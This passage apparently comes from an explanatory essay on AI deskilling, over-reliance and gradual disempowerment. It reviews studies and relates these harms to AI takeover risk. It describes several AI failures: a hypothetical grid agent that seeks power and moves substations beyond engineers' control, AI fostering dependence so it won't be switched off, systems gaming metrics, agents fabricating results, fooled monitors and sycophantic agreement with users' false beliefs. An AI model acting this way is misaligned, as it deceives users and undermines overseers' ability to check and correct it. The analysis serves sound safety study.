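Any loss of skill must also be weighed against the benefit of AI while it is in use. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covered 17,604 routine examinations and found a much smaller gain, from 27.3% to 29.5%. The gain came mainly from very small growths, and AI made no difference to the detection of advanced ones.

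If a hospital gains 8.1 points in adenoma detection when the software is on and loses the Polish study's 6 points when it is off, it finds more adenomas overall as long as the software is on for more than about 43% of examinations. If the gain is only 2.2 points, that threshold rises to about 73%. Budzyń and colleagues give a reason to doubt the larger gain. Doctors in the randomised trials may have done worse than usual on their days without AI, which would have made the software look better than it was.

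### Learning with the answer at hand

AI may also keep beginners from acquiring skills, and randomised experiments provide better evidence on this than we have on experienced doctors losing them. In a study for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers, most in junior jobs. They had to learn Trio, a set of ready-made tools for writing programs that do several things at once, and had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

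People with the chatbot averaged 50%, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill people most need to check a machine's work. The chatbot group finished about two minutes sooner, but this could have been chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions, which used up much of the time the chatbot saved.

The participants' scores seem to have depended heavily on how they used the chatbot. In Anthropic's summary of the trial, 12 people let it write or repair their code, and their average scores ranged from 24% to 39% depending on the method. Another 12 asked it for explanations, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65% or more, about as well as people who had no chatbot. The highest average, 86%, came from just two people. But the participants chose their own approach, and those who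 asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

The trial also measured learning only minutes after the task. A programmer who uses Trio every day for a year might catch up, or might keep asking the chatbot and never learn the library. Participants were told to work as fast as possible, which would tempt anyone to delegate, though many employers give the same instruction.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial in school mathematics that compared an ordinary chatbot with a tutor designed to withhold answers. Pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did worse once they had to work without it, while the tutor largely avoided this harm. Because the researchers, not the pupils, decided who used which version, the difference is good evidence that a tool's design affects how much people learn from it. The result also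 suggests a fairly simple remedy, at least for teachers, who can choose the tool, though pupils can still use an ordinary chatbot at home.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when asking was easier, and those who asked did worse in the last round. People who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

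Some people do better work with AI but can't keep it up without AI, which is a milder problem than losing a skill they already had. Shen and Tamkin mention an experiment in which AI improved people's writing, but the improvement disappeared when they wrote the next piece on their own. They also mention consultants without technical training who could do data analysis with AI but not without it. Both groups could become dependent on AI, but neither was reported to have become worse than it was at the start.

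The evidence over longer periods comes from observing people's habits rather than from experiments. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice associated with AI went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those who had qualified for one of two major international competitions. Among users who started in the AI era and reached the competition for university students, those who had moved further towards this pattern tended to do better where AI was forbidden.

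This does not show that AI is harmless for talented people. The paper's explanation is that the qualifying rounds select those who use AI to practise more and exclude those who use it instead of practising. If so, exams without AI are useful, because two programmers can hand in the same AI-assisted program and differ greatly in what they understand. But the researchers inferred AI use from people's records, and good programmers may simply use it differently.

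### Handing over personal decisions

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who work mainly with information. Respondents said they put in less mental effort and felt less confident when they used generative AI. This is weak evidence that people hand over their judgement. Shen and Tamkin note that such surveys can't show what causes what. Good tools are also meant to reduce effort, so the shopkeeper with her calculator would report less effort too.

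In an Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They were concerned with conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment. Losing a skill counts only if it has one of these effects, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

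The researchers could not see most of what people did after a conversation, so they mainly measured the potential for harm. One Claude model filtered out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as technical ones, and another rated the rest as mild, moderate or severe. For example, a conversation has mild potential for handing over actions if the user asks "should I send this now?" but stays in charge, and severe potential if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary. The last row covers dependence, which the researchers treated as a warning sign rather than a harm.

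| What the conversation involves | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible distortion of beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Handing over value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over personal actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Dependence on AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |

Handing over actions is the most common of these at the mild level and the rarest at the severe one. Many people ask what to write to a partner or an employer, but few let the AI run their lives. In severe cases, some users asked whether they should shower or eat first. Others had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before replying.

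Distorted belief, the most common severe problem, typically involves Claude agreeing with a user who already suspected a plot or believed he had a special spiritual calling. Such users often want to hear that they are right, so they have not handed their judgement to the machine, though they may leave the conversation with worse beliefs than people who have.

A smaller number of conversations showed signs that harm had followed. In about one in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and, in some cases, acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In about one in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may not return to tell the chatbot.

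A low rate can still affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varies by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software.

The ratings are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a mild case could be rated moderate, or a moderate one severe, and still fall within that margin. The researchers also rated each conversation separately, which would miss a man who asks one sensible question about his marriage every evening for a year and never decides anything himself. The study was led by Anthropic's own researchers and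 covers only Claude, so other chatbots may be better or worse.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs. This matters because developers use people's preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic trains to predict which answers people will prefer. In their test, choosing answers by its scores didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common, so this part of training wouldn't remove the problem.

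In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have been relying more on Claude. But more vulnerable users may also have started sending ratings, or users with ordinary technical complaints may have sent fewer as the models improved.

### Whether the losses last

Over-reliance is the best supported of these findings, since false advice changed the judgements of trained readers under controlled conditions. There is also good evidence that people lose skills or fail to gain them, but only for a few tasks and over minutes or months. If the harm in Claim C is a lasting loss of human ability, the claim also requires that the losses persist, that they spread across many kinds of work and that too few people keep the skills to teach the rest.

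Nobody has measured whether relying on machines makes a whole society lose skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains part of the reason. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but these don't show what the users learned. Experiments do measure learning, but with about a thousand participants at most. The paper found only two large sources of data that also measured learning, one of them a platform built for teaching. It considers the immediate benefit of AI beyond dispute, because randomised experiments reliably find that people do better while they have its help. That benefit can hide a loss, because people hand in better work even if they are learning less.

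Teachers used to notice declining skills when they marked their pupils' work, but automated marking removes that check. Software that claims to detect AI-written text is too unreliable to show which pupils did their own writing. A proper study would test the same people without AI every few years and compare them with similar people who rarely use it. People who rarely use AI are getting harder to find, now that more than a billion people use it.

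## How a whole society could lose control without any AI seeking it

A society can lose a skill without losing control over what the skill was for. Most people in rich countries couldn't grow enough to feed themselves, but farmers still produce what consumers like to eat, because consumers have money to spend and votes to cast. People could also keep all their skills and lose their influence because nobody needed them any more. So reliance on AI would lead to a permanent loss of control only if people could no longer use money, votes or other means to get institutions to do what they want.

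### Getting what you measure

The first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes one way a society could lose control without any AI seeking it. (The second half is about systems that do seek influence.) A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because nobody can test that by trial and error. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to help people far more with goals they can measure quickly than with goals they can't.

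Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 80% of them, or 800. One AI system plans better patrols and prevents 10% of the burglaries, so reports fall to 720. Another makes the report form so tedious that only 60% of victims finish it, so reports fall to 600. If the city judges the systems by the number of reports, it will keep the one with the tedious form, even though nobody wanted to hide crime and neither system sought power.

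People can usually repair a bad measure. The city could, for example, survey residents about burglaries. Christiano thinks such repairs will work for a while, but a system that learns from the survey may find it easier to reassure residents than to protect them. As the systems become more complex, people would have to leave the repairs to AI too, and that AI would also learn to satisfy some measure. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would grow richer on paper while their advisers misled them about what their money achieved. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, since they really would be better off for some time.

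Christiano says this could happen if researchers fail to make AI that tries to do what its users intend, so his story does involve misalignment. It doesn't need a system that sets out to gain power, though a police system that learns to suppress complaints also becomes harder to correct. The claim most open to doubt is that fixing the measures will become too difficult for people. Governments have often noticed and changed foolish targets they had set for schools and hospitals. Christiano gives reasons to expect such corrections to get harder, but he doesn't estimate when they would become too hard.

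### Institutions that need people

In the story told by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, every AI system could follow its instructions and people could still lose their influence. Jan Kulveit gives a short version in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*. Economies and states serve people mostly because people are extremely useful to them, so we should expect them to serve people less well once human thinking is no longer useful. The full argument has six claims:

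1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, people will find it harder to steer them, and the institutions will have less reason to serve people.
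4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Because the institutions influence one another, trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

A version titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* appeared as a position paper at a machine-learning conference. Its argument is based on history and economic reasoning, not experiments.

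In the economy, people matter as workers and customers. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. A customer can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. If AI does that work more cheaply, she has less to spend, and a strike by her union loses its force. A business so harmful that nobody wants to work for it could use competent AI instead. Wages might not give much warning. Kulveit and colleagues plot a simplified model in which wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over the last.

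Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps thanks to shares or state payments, but have less and less influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities, even though their country looks rich.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers usually disappeared when their society lost out to others, which limited how destructive a belief could become. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which praises this part of the paper, says more bluntly that culture has had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. AI systems that write and recommend content and reply to one another could keep an idea going even if it harmed people.

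The paper gives a small early example of this from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into a volatile, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and other companies' models later slipped into the same character after a few lines of prompting. But developers noticed and now usually adjust their products to prevent it. The example shows AI spreading a cultural change, but also people correcting it.

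States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who turn up for work, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. It might still hold elections, but the winners could depend on AI to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant.

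### The oil states

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on its people's work. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison for a future in which states get most of their revenue by taxing AI capital.

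A general strike puts less pressure on a government that relies less on taxes on wages. If a strike halves the revenue from those taxes, a government that gets 80% of its income from them loses 40% of its income and has to negotiate, while one that gets only 10% from them loses 5% and can wait for the strike to end.

The comparison with oil states shows that a government can last for decades without depending much on its citizens' taxes, but not that it must stop listening to them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while several Gulf monarchies allow few political rights but spend heavily on their citizens. The institutions a country has when the money arrives seem to matter a great deal, and many rich countries already have elections and independent courts. But the comparison also understates the danger in one way, because oil states still need people to run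 the ministries and guard the palace, and AI might be able to do both.

### When one institution can't rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can work against people as easily as for them. The state could step in if the market stopped serving people, and people could protest if the state failed them. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to sway governments and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have a similar reason to lobby against rules that protect those workers, and would have more money to do so as they replaced more of them.

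Protecting people from poverty when machines take their jobs can still leave them politically vulnerable. Suppose machines do most jobs, and the state taxes the owners and pays everybody an income. People are no longer poor, but they now depend on the state for their only income and no longer fund it through taxes. A minister who dislikes their protests can threaten to cut off that income, and they can't respond by withholding taxes.

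If institutions fail to correct one another, people might fail to reverse the loss of control, which could make it permanent. Kulveit and colleagues show convincingly that institutions could fail in this way, but not that they would. In many countries, public opinion and the state eventually turned against the tobacco companies despite their lobbying.

### Unneeded is different from unskilled

Popular accounts combine this argument with the fear of deskilling. CBS News, for example, includes the loss of skills, knowledge and critical thinking in its description of gradual disempowerment. But in its main example, a hammer manufacturer finds that robots make hammers far faster than its workers and that AI agents can run the business side. Practice wouldn't help these workers, because the owner no longer needs their skills, even if they still have them.

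People can also lose a skill but keep their influence. A pilot who has forgotten how to land by hand still has bargaining power as long as the law requires a pilot in the cockpit.

Kulveit and colleagues come closest to describing deskilling with what they call anticipatory disinvestment. A hospital that expects software to read every scan in ten years has little reason to train radiologists now, and a student has little reason to become one. People end up without the skill, but only because they expected nobody to need it. If the software turns out worse than promised, the hospital may have to use it anyway.

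The paper therefore supports part of the popular claim, because it gives reasons to think that people could permanently lose control without any AI seeking power. But it gives no evidence that lost skills would be the cause. A country whose doctors and programmers stayed fully skilled would face the same pressure to replace them. Weaker judgement might still make the process harder to stop. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay by a self-described newcomer to the field, points out that existing models assume a society that can still think well enough to notice what is happening and respond.

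### How fast competition could work

Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the pressure to competition. A company that insists on human oversight may be slower and more expensive than a competitor that leaves decisions to AI, and so lose business.

Suppose that firms without human review start with 10% of a market, which makes them one-ninth the size of the rest. If they grow 20% a year faster relative to the rest, the ratio between the two groups is multiplied by 1.2 each year. They reach half the market when the ratio reaches 1, which takes

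ln 9 / ln 1.2 ≈ 12 years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With an advantage of only 3%, it takes about 74 years. The table also gives the time to reach other shares.

| Yearly advantage | A quarter of the market | Half | Nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 years | 12 years | 24 years |
| 10% | 12 years | 23 years | 46 years |
| 3% | 37 years | 74 years | 149 years |

This can happen without any firm changing its policy, because customers move to cheaper or faster firms. Many firms would probably also copy their successful rivals, which would speed it up. But the calculation assumes that review is only a burden, and Epoch AI's tests suggest that a research firm that dropped all review today might well lose customers.

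The law can change how much a firm gains by dropping review. Say that review costs a firm $20 per case, and that without it one extra case in 1,000 goes badly wrong and costs the customer $30,000, an average of $30 per case. A firm that has to compensate every victim would save $20 by dropping review but pay out $30, so it keeps its reviewers. If only half the victims can prove who was at fault, the firm pays out $15 and gains $5 by dropping review. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Austin ML Journal Club's summary of an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that markets can reward safety in aviation and self-driving cars, where people can trace the harm and liability is clear, but fail to do so in social media, where people can't trace it.

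Liability won't always keep human reviewers in place, however. If better software cuts the extra failures to one in 10,000, the expected harm is only $3 per case, and even a firm that compensates every victim will drop its reviewers. Customers may be better off as a result. But if each firm's decision also slightly reduces human influence over the economy, nobody can sue for that loss, because it has no particular victim. Liability can even weaken oversight. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* mentions institutions that are unwilling to respond to failures because they fear liability.

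Customers could also refuse to deal with firms that have no human review. If 30% of the market did so, those firms could never get more than 70%, but they would still reach half the market in about 15 years if they had a 20% advantage in competing for the other customers. A law requiring human review would, in principle, remove the advantage altogether. But a firm might comply by hiring somebody to click "Accept", like the officials in Hochman's story, and its foreign competitors might not have to comply at all. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to face similar pressure from one another, especially over defence.

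### Who would still give the orders?

If AI stays obedient, somebody still has to tell it what to do. Shareholders would own the companies, and citizens would elect the governments. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes organising AI agents as companies with human owners. It responds to the fear of disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs.

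This would prevent the most extreme outcome, since humanity has not lost control if some people still have it. But it may not help everybody else. In the mathematical model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), if AI remains a tool, the outcome for everybody else depends on how much the people who control it care about them. Laws protect ordinary people only if they still bind after those people have lost their leverage. Laws requiring elections are one example, and the experience of the oil states suggests that it is easier to keep established elections than to introduce them.

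Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even the owners would keep control. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes. One approves every major decision herself, and her wealth grows by 5% a year. The other leaves everything to AI and earns 15%. After 20 years, the first investor is more than two and a half times as rich as before, but her share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 14%. This is a small example of relative disempowerment. She could keep up by delegating too, but then she would make fewer decisions herself. The paper mentions the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

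The investor who delegates can still dismiss his AI or sell his shares, so he has kept more control than the story may suggest. How much that control helps him depends on whether he can tell when to use it. thezvi considers gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario even if AI serves its users faithfully, because they would keep choosing to give it more power.

The control that most people lose need not go to someone else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that several parties can lose control at once. It cites a 2025 figure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the use of language models that businesses connect to their own software. If one of these services failed, many companies could lose control of their operations at the same time without the provider gaining anything.

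### Would people notice and resist?

Good AI advice might help people see the drift and correct it. An honest adviser could tell the city that its burglary figures had improved only because of the tedious form. This is a strong reply to Christiano's story, in which people fail largely because they don't understand what is going on. However, he thinks honest advice will be hard to train for, because it is easier to measure whether people like an answer than whether it helped them find out the truth. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

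Advice can also mislead by what it leaves out. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, RAND policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes what he calls agenda control, in which AI shapes the options people see but doesn't vote on them. A mayor may choose freely among three budgets that an AI drafted and never learn about a fourth that she would have preferred.

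AI advice helps less with the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people can understand a bad incentive and still follow it. A manager may know exactly where the industry is heading and drop human review anyway, because her firm would otherwise go bankrupt. AI advice could solve that problem only by helping rivals reach and keep agreements.

Past automation supports the expectation that people will stay in control. Machines have taken over weaving, washing and arithmetic, and people have found other work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines did narrow tasks. A calculator does the sum, but somebody has to work out which sum to do and why, and AI increasingly does that too. Past automation is therefore reassuring only if people will remain better than machines at something others are willing to pay for.

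Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses history to make a different objection. He complains that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback only makes things worse and people slide towards catastrophe with little resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička thinks that today's threatened workers, many of them highly skilled, may be better able to organise. He also expects countries to diverge, which makes a single, worldwide loss of control less likely. The European Union, for example, may be better placed than the United States to cushion the loss of jobs.

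He argues persuasively that a smooth decline is improbable, but he admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Resistance would therefore have to succeed early, while people could still do damage by refusing to work, and win protections that lasted afterwards. It would also have to spread between countries, because Christiano expects those that slow AI down to fall behind the others economically and militarily.

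### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for lasting human control is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They think people and organisations would stay in charge and that controlling AI would become a growing share of their work.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that this doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. A new ability affects society only after developers have turned it into a product, people have learned to use it, and organisations have changed their rules and routines. A better model does little to speed up changes in organisations. For example, air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks are obvious. Each stage also gives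 people a chance to decide how to use the technology. In medicine, malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation discourage doctors from leaving decisions to a chatbot. In one survey, only about 12% of American doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

Those figures are old, and the models are much better now. The US defence department's AI platform suggests that a large bureaucracy can adopt AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that using a tool is different from reorganising how an institution makes decisions. The mistaken report about the Chinese ship partly supports both views, since an analyst relied on a chatbot but officials could still call off the boarding.

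If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, the market calculation should use an advantage closer to 3% than to 20%. That would give people far more time to respond, but it wouldn't show where the process ends. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* raises the concern that Narayanan's own picture leads to systems that can replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what will follow the period they describe.

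Narayanan told O'Reilly that AI safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions" and needs no pause. This is plausible for accidents with identifiable victims but less clear for gradual disempowerment, where the answer depends partly on why firms employ people to control AI. If AI works badly without these people, they have real power. If firms employ them only because the law requires it, they would lose that power if the law were repealed, and firms have a reason to seek repeal.

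### What the figures can show

Few of the available figures measure how far decisions have already passed to AI. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this shift, but we would also see it in the years before competition eliminated the supervisors. EconoTimes describes a broader loss of influence as a possible future rather than something researchers have measured. The survey of doctors and the 88% figure cover who uses AI and who supplies it, and provide little evidence of who makes the decisions.

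Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking more direct signs, such as the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. They would also measure the complexity of new laws as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. Boudreaux would look at how often people override AI, how long they get to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles.

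Even good data of this kind would be easy to misread. If a bank's loan officers override 8% of the AI's recommendations one year and 2% the next, the software may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking its recommendations carefully. Someone would have to re-examine a sample of the accepted recommendations to find out. In the economy as a whole, labour's share of output is probably a better guide than wages, which could rise for years before collapsing.

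## Whether the two dangers compete or feed each other

Whether an AI system seeks power and whether people keep their judgement are separate questions, so evidence that people are losing their judgement does not show that takeover is nothing to worry about. Warnings about AI often obscure this by beginning with "the real danger is", which implies that there is only one.

Some writers who use the phrase mean something narrower. Šucha (2026), in *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, contrasts the harm AI does through its mistakes with the harm it does through its successes, which arises because each time a machine does a task well, somebody misses a chance to practise it. This claim concerns how dependence arises, and it is compatible with any view about whether AI would take over.

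Since the two questions are separate, there are four combinations. Imagine an electricity company that lets an AI agent run a regional grid.

Suppose the agent doesn't seek power and the engineers keep their judgement. The agent will still make mistakes, such as overloading a line because it misread a weather forecast, and criminals may misuse it. But the engineers can see what happened and fix the problem. They could still lose their influence if the company decided it no longer needed them, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

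Now suppose the agent doesn't seek power but the engineers have lost their judgement. The agent is told to cut costs, so it postpones maintenance year after year, and nobody left at the company understands the inspection reports well enough to object. When a storm brings the lines down, no one can restart the grid by hand. Better alignment might have prevented the bad maintenance schedule, but people would still have been unable to restart the grid. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a similar point in an essay quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Even if AI is perfectly aligned, they wrote, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

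If the agent does seek power and the engineers are still good at their work, they work against each other. The engineers keep interrupting the agent's plans, so it starts moving control of the substations to equipment they can't reach. An engineer asks why a substation no longer responds to manual commands, and the company disconnects the agent. This ends well only if the engineers notice in time and the agent can't outwit them.

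The worst combination is an agent that seeks power and engineers who can't judge its work. The agent then doesn't have to break into anything to gain control, because a manager can approve the transfer when it appears as an efficiency measure on page 40 of a report.

### How each danger makes the other worse

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that the harms of existing AI could magnify other threats to humanity. Handing judgement to machines could magnify the threat of AI takeover in several ways.

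People who can't assess a system's work will struggle to notice when it is pursuing a goal they didn't intend. For example, an agent may submit the same maintenance schedule whether it is postponing work to save money or to keep the engineers busy elsewhere. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents itself wears down people's ability to tell the difference, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents act faster than anyone can read, and they ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention.

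Inattention could also help cause misalignment, because developers use people's approval to train and evaluate agents. A tired user accepts a weak but well-written plan that an alert user would reject. If developers count every approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user even less attentive. Nobody has measured this whole loop, but there is evidence for parts of it, such as users' high ratings of potentially disempowering conversations with Claude. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents that hit obstacles fabricated files or gave unsupported results instead of reporting failure.

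Handing over authority also makes it easier for a power-seeking system to succeed. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice if an AI tried to wipe them out, and would turn the computers off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version of this argument, in which a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it runs on, automated the whole economy, gave it access to weapons and failed to shut it down, and people could refuse at any of these points.

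Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints offer little protection, because a superintelligence could manipulate people into letting it through. But a power-seeking system may not need to manipulate anyone. If competition has already pushed companies and armies to automate, several checkpoints will be open by the time it appears. Schmidt's question also assumes that people understand what they are looking at and can manage with the computers off.

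A power-seeking system would have a reason to encourage dependence. The coffee robot could protect itself by becoming so hard to replace that nobody dared to switch it off. A rule against disabling the off switch wouldn't prevent this, and to an observer it would look like good service. The incidents of 2026 don't show a model deliberately encouraging dependence.

Fear of takeover can in turn lead people to rely more on machines. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that using one advanced AI agent to monitor another is now typical. This is sensible when agents take more steps than a person could read. But the people in charge then depend on one machine's assessment of another, and the same thing may fool both, as happened with Mythos 5 and its monitor.

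The two dangers compete in one respect. If people already accept whatever a machine suggests, it has less reason to seize control. Takeover in the strict sense becomes less likely, but only because people have already given up much of their control.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 10% chance that some AI system seeks control over humanity. Against watchful people, who can assess its work and do without it, the system succeeds 5% of the time. Against dependent people it succeeds 40% of the time. The chance of a takeover is then

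0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% for watchful people, and

0.10 × 0.40 = 4% for dependent people.

Dependence makes a takeover eight times as likely, although the machine is the same in both cases.

People could also permanently lose control through gradual disempowerment, which needs no power-seeking. Suppose that, without a takeover, the chance of this is 1% for watchful people and 5% for dependent people. The total chance of losing control is then 4% + (96% × 5%) = 8.8% for dependent people and about 1.5% for watchful people. The table shows how these totals change if developers make power-seeking less likely. All the figures are invented.

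| Chance that a system seeks control | Total risk for watchful people | Total risk for dependent people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| 0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Halving the chance of power-seeking lowers the total by 1.9 percentage points for dependent people, but by less than 0.3 points for watchful people. The people least able to check the machines therefore benefit most from safer ones. The 10% chance of power-seeking might also change. If careless approvals during training raised it to 15%, the total for dependent people would be 10.7%.

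With these numbers, keeping people watchful does more good than eliminating power-seeking, but with other numbers the reverse is true. If a system could succeed 90% of the time against watchful people and 95% against dependent ones, the chance of takeover would be 9% with watchful people and 9.5% with dependent ones, so only reducing power-seeking would make much difference. Human judgement protects people best against systems that can fool an inattentive supervisor but not an attentive one.

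Some critics think we can concentrate on human weaknesses and mostly set aside AI takeover, because AI can do terrible harm only if people are careless, greedy or unwise. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we need to study how a takeover might happen to know which weaknesses matter most. They also doubt that people can overcome their weaknesses well enough. The critics could count every mistake in building AI as a human weakness, but then "fix human weaknesses" would be no more useful than "avoid mistakes".

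### Which remedies address which danger

Bengio's predictor without goals, or an AI that reliably obeyed, would make power-seeking less likely but would do little to stop people ceding their judgement. The electricity company's managers could still accept forecasts they didn't understand, and might do so more readily if they knew the machine was honest. The officials in Hochman's story had an obedient AI and still kept clicking "Accept".

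Altman and Brockman propose limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Such limits could help with both dangers if somebody could define and enforce them. But because the limits are relative, a society could exceed them if its people lost skills, even if the machines did not improve.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI companies to have outside evaluators working inside them, and wants the government to have the power to halt development of models that are too hard to contain. The Business Times reports that he would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. These measures mainly address the danger from the machines themselves. They give people time to examine a new model, which helps only if those people examine it well.

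Human approval has the same limitation. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship could assess the original intelligence, but a manager who can't read a grid plan adds little by signing it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that approvers understand the work, gain nothing from approving it and have no targets for how much they review.

They also want deliberate friction. Mitchell told CBS News that technology companies try to make everything frictionless, but that a well-placed obstacle can draw attention to something people would otherwise miss. For example, a user might have to write down her own decision before seeing the agent's or, before a risky step, say what evidence would change her mind. This works against automation bias and gives her a better chance of noticing an agent that is collecting access it doesn't need.

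When a system asks for approval too often, people get tired and click through without thinking, which is what the questions were meant to prevent. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore save human approval for decisions that need judgement and let software check the rest. They also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. A company that builds such systems may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

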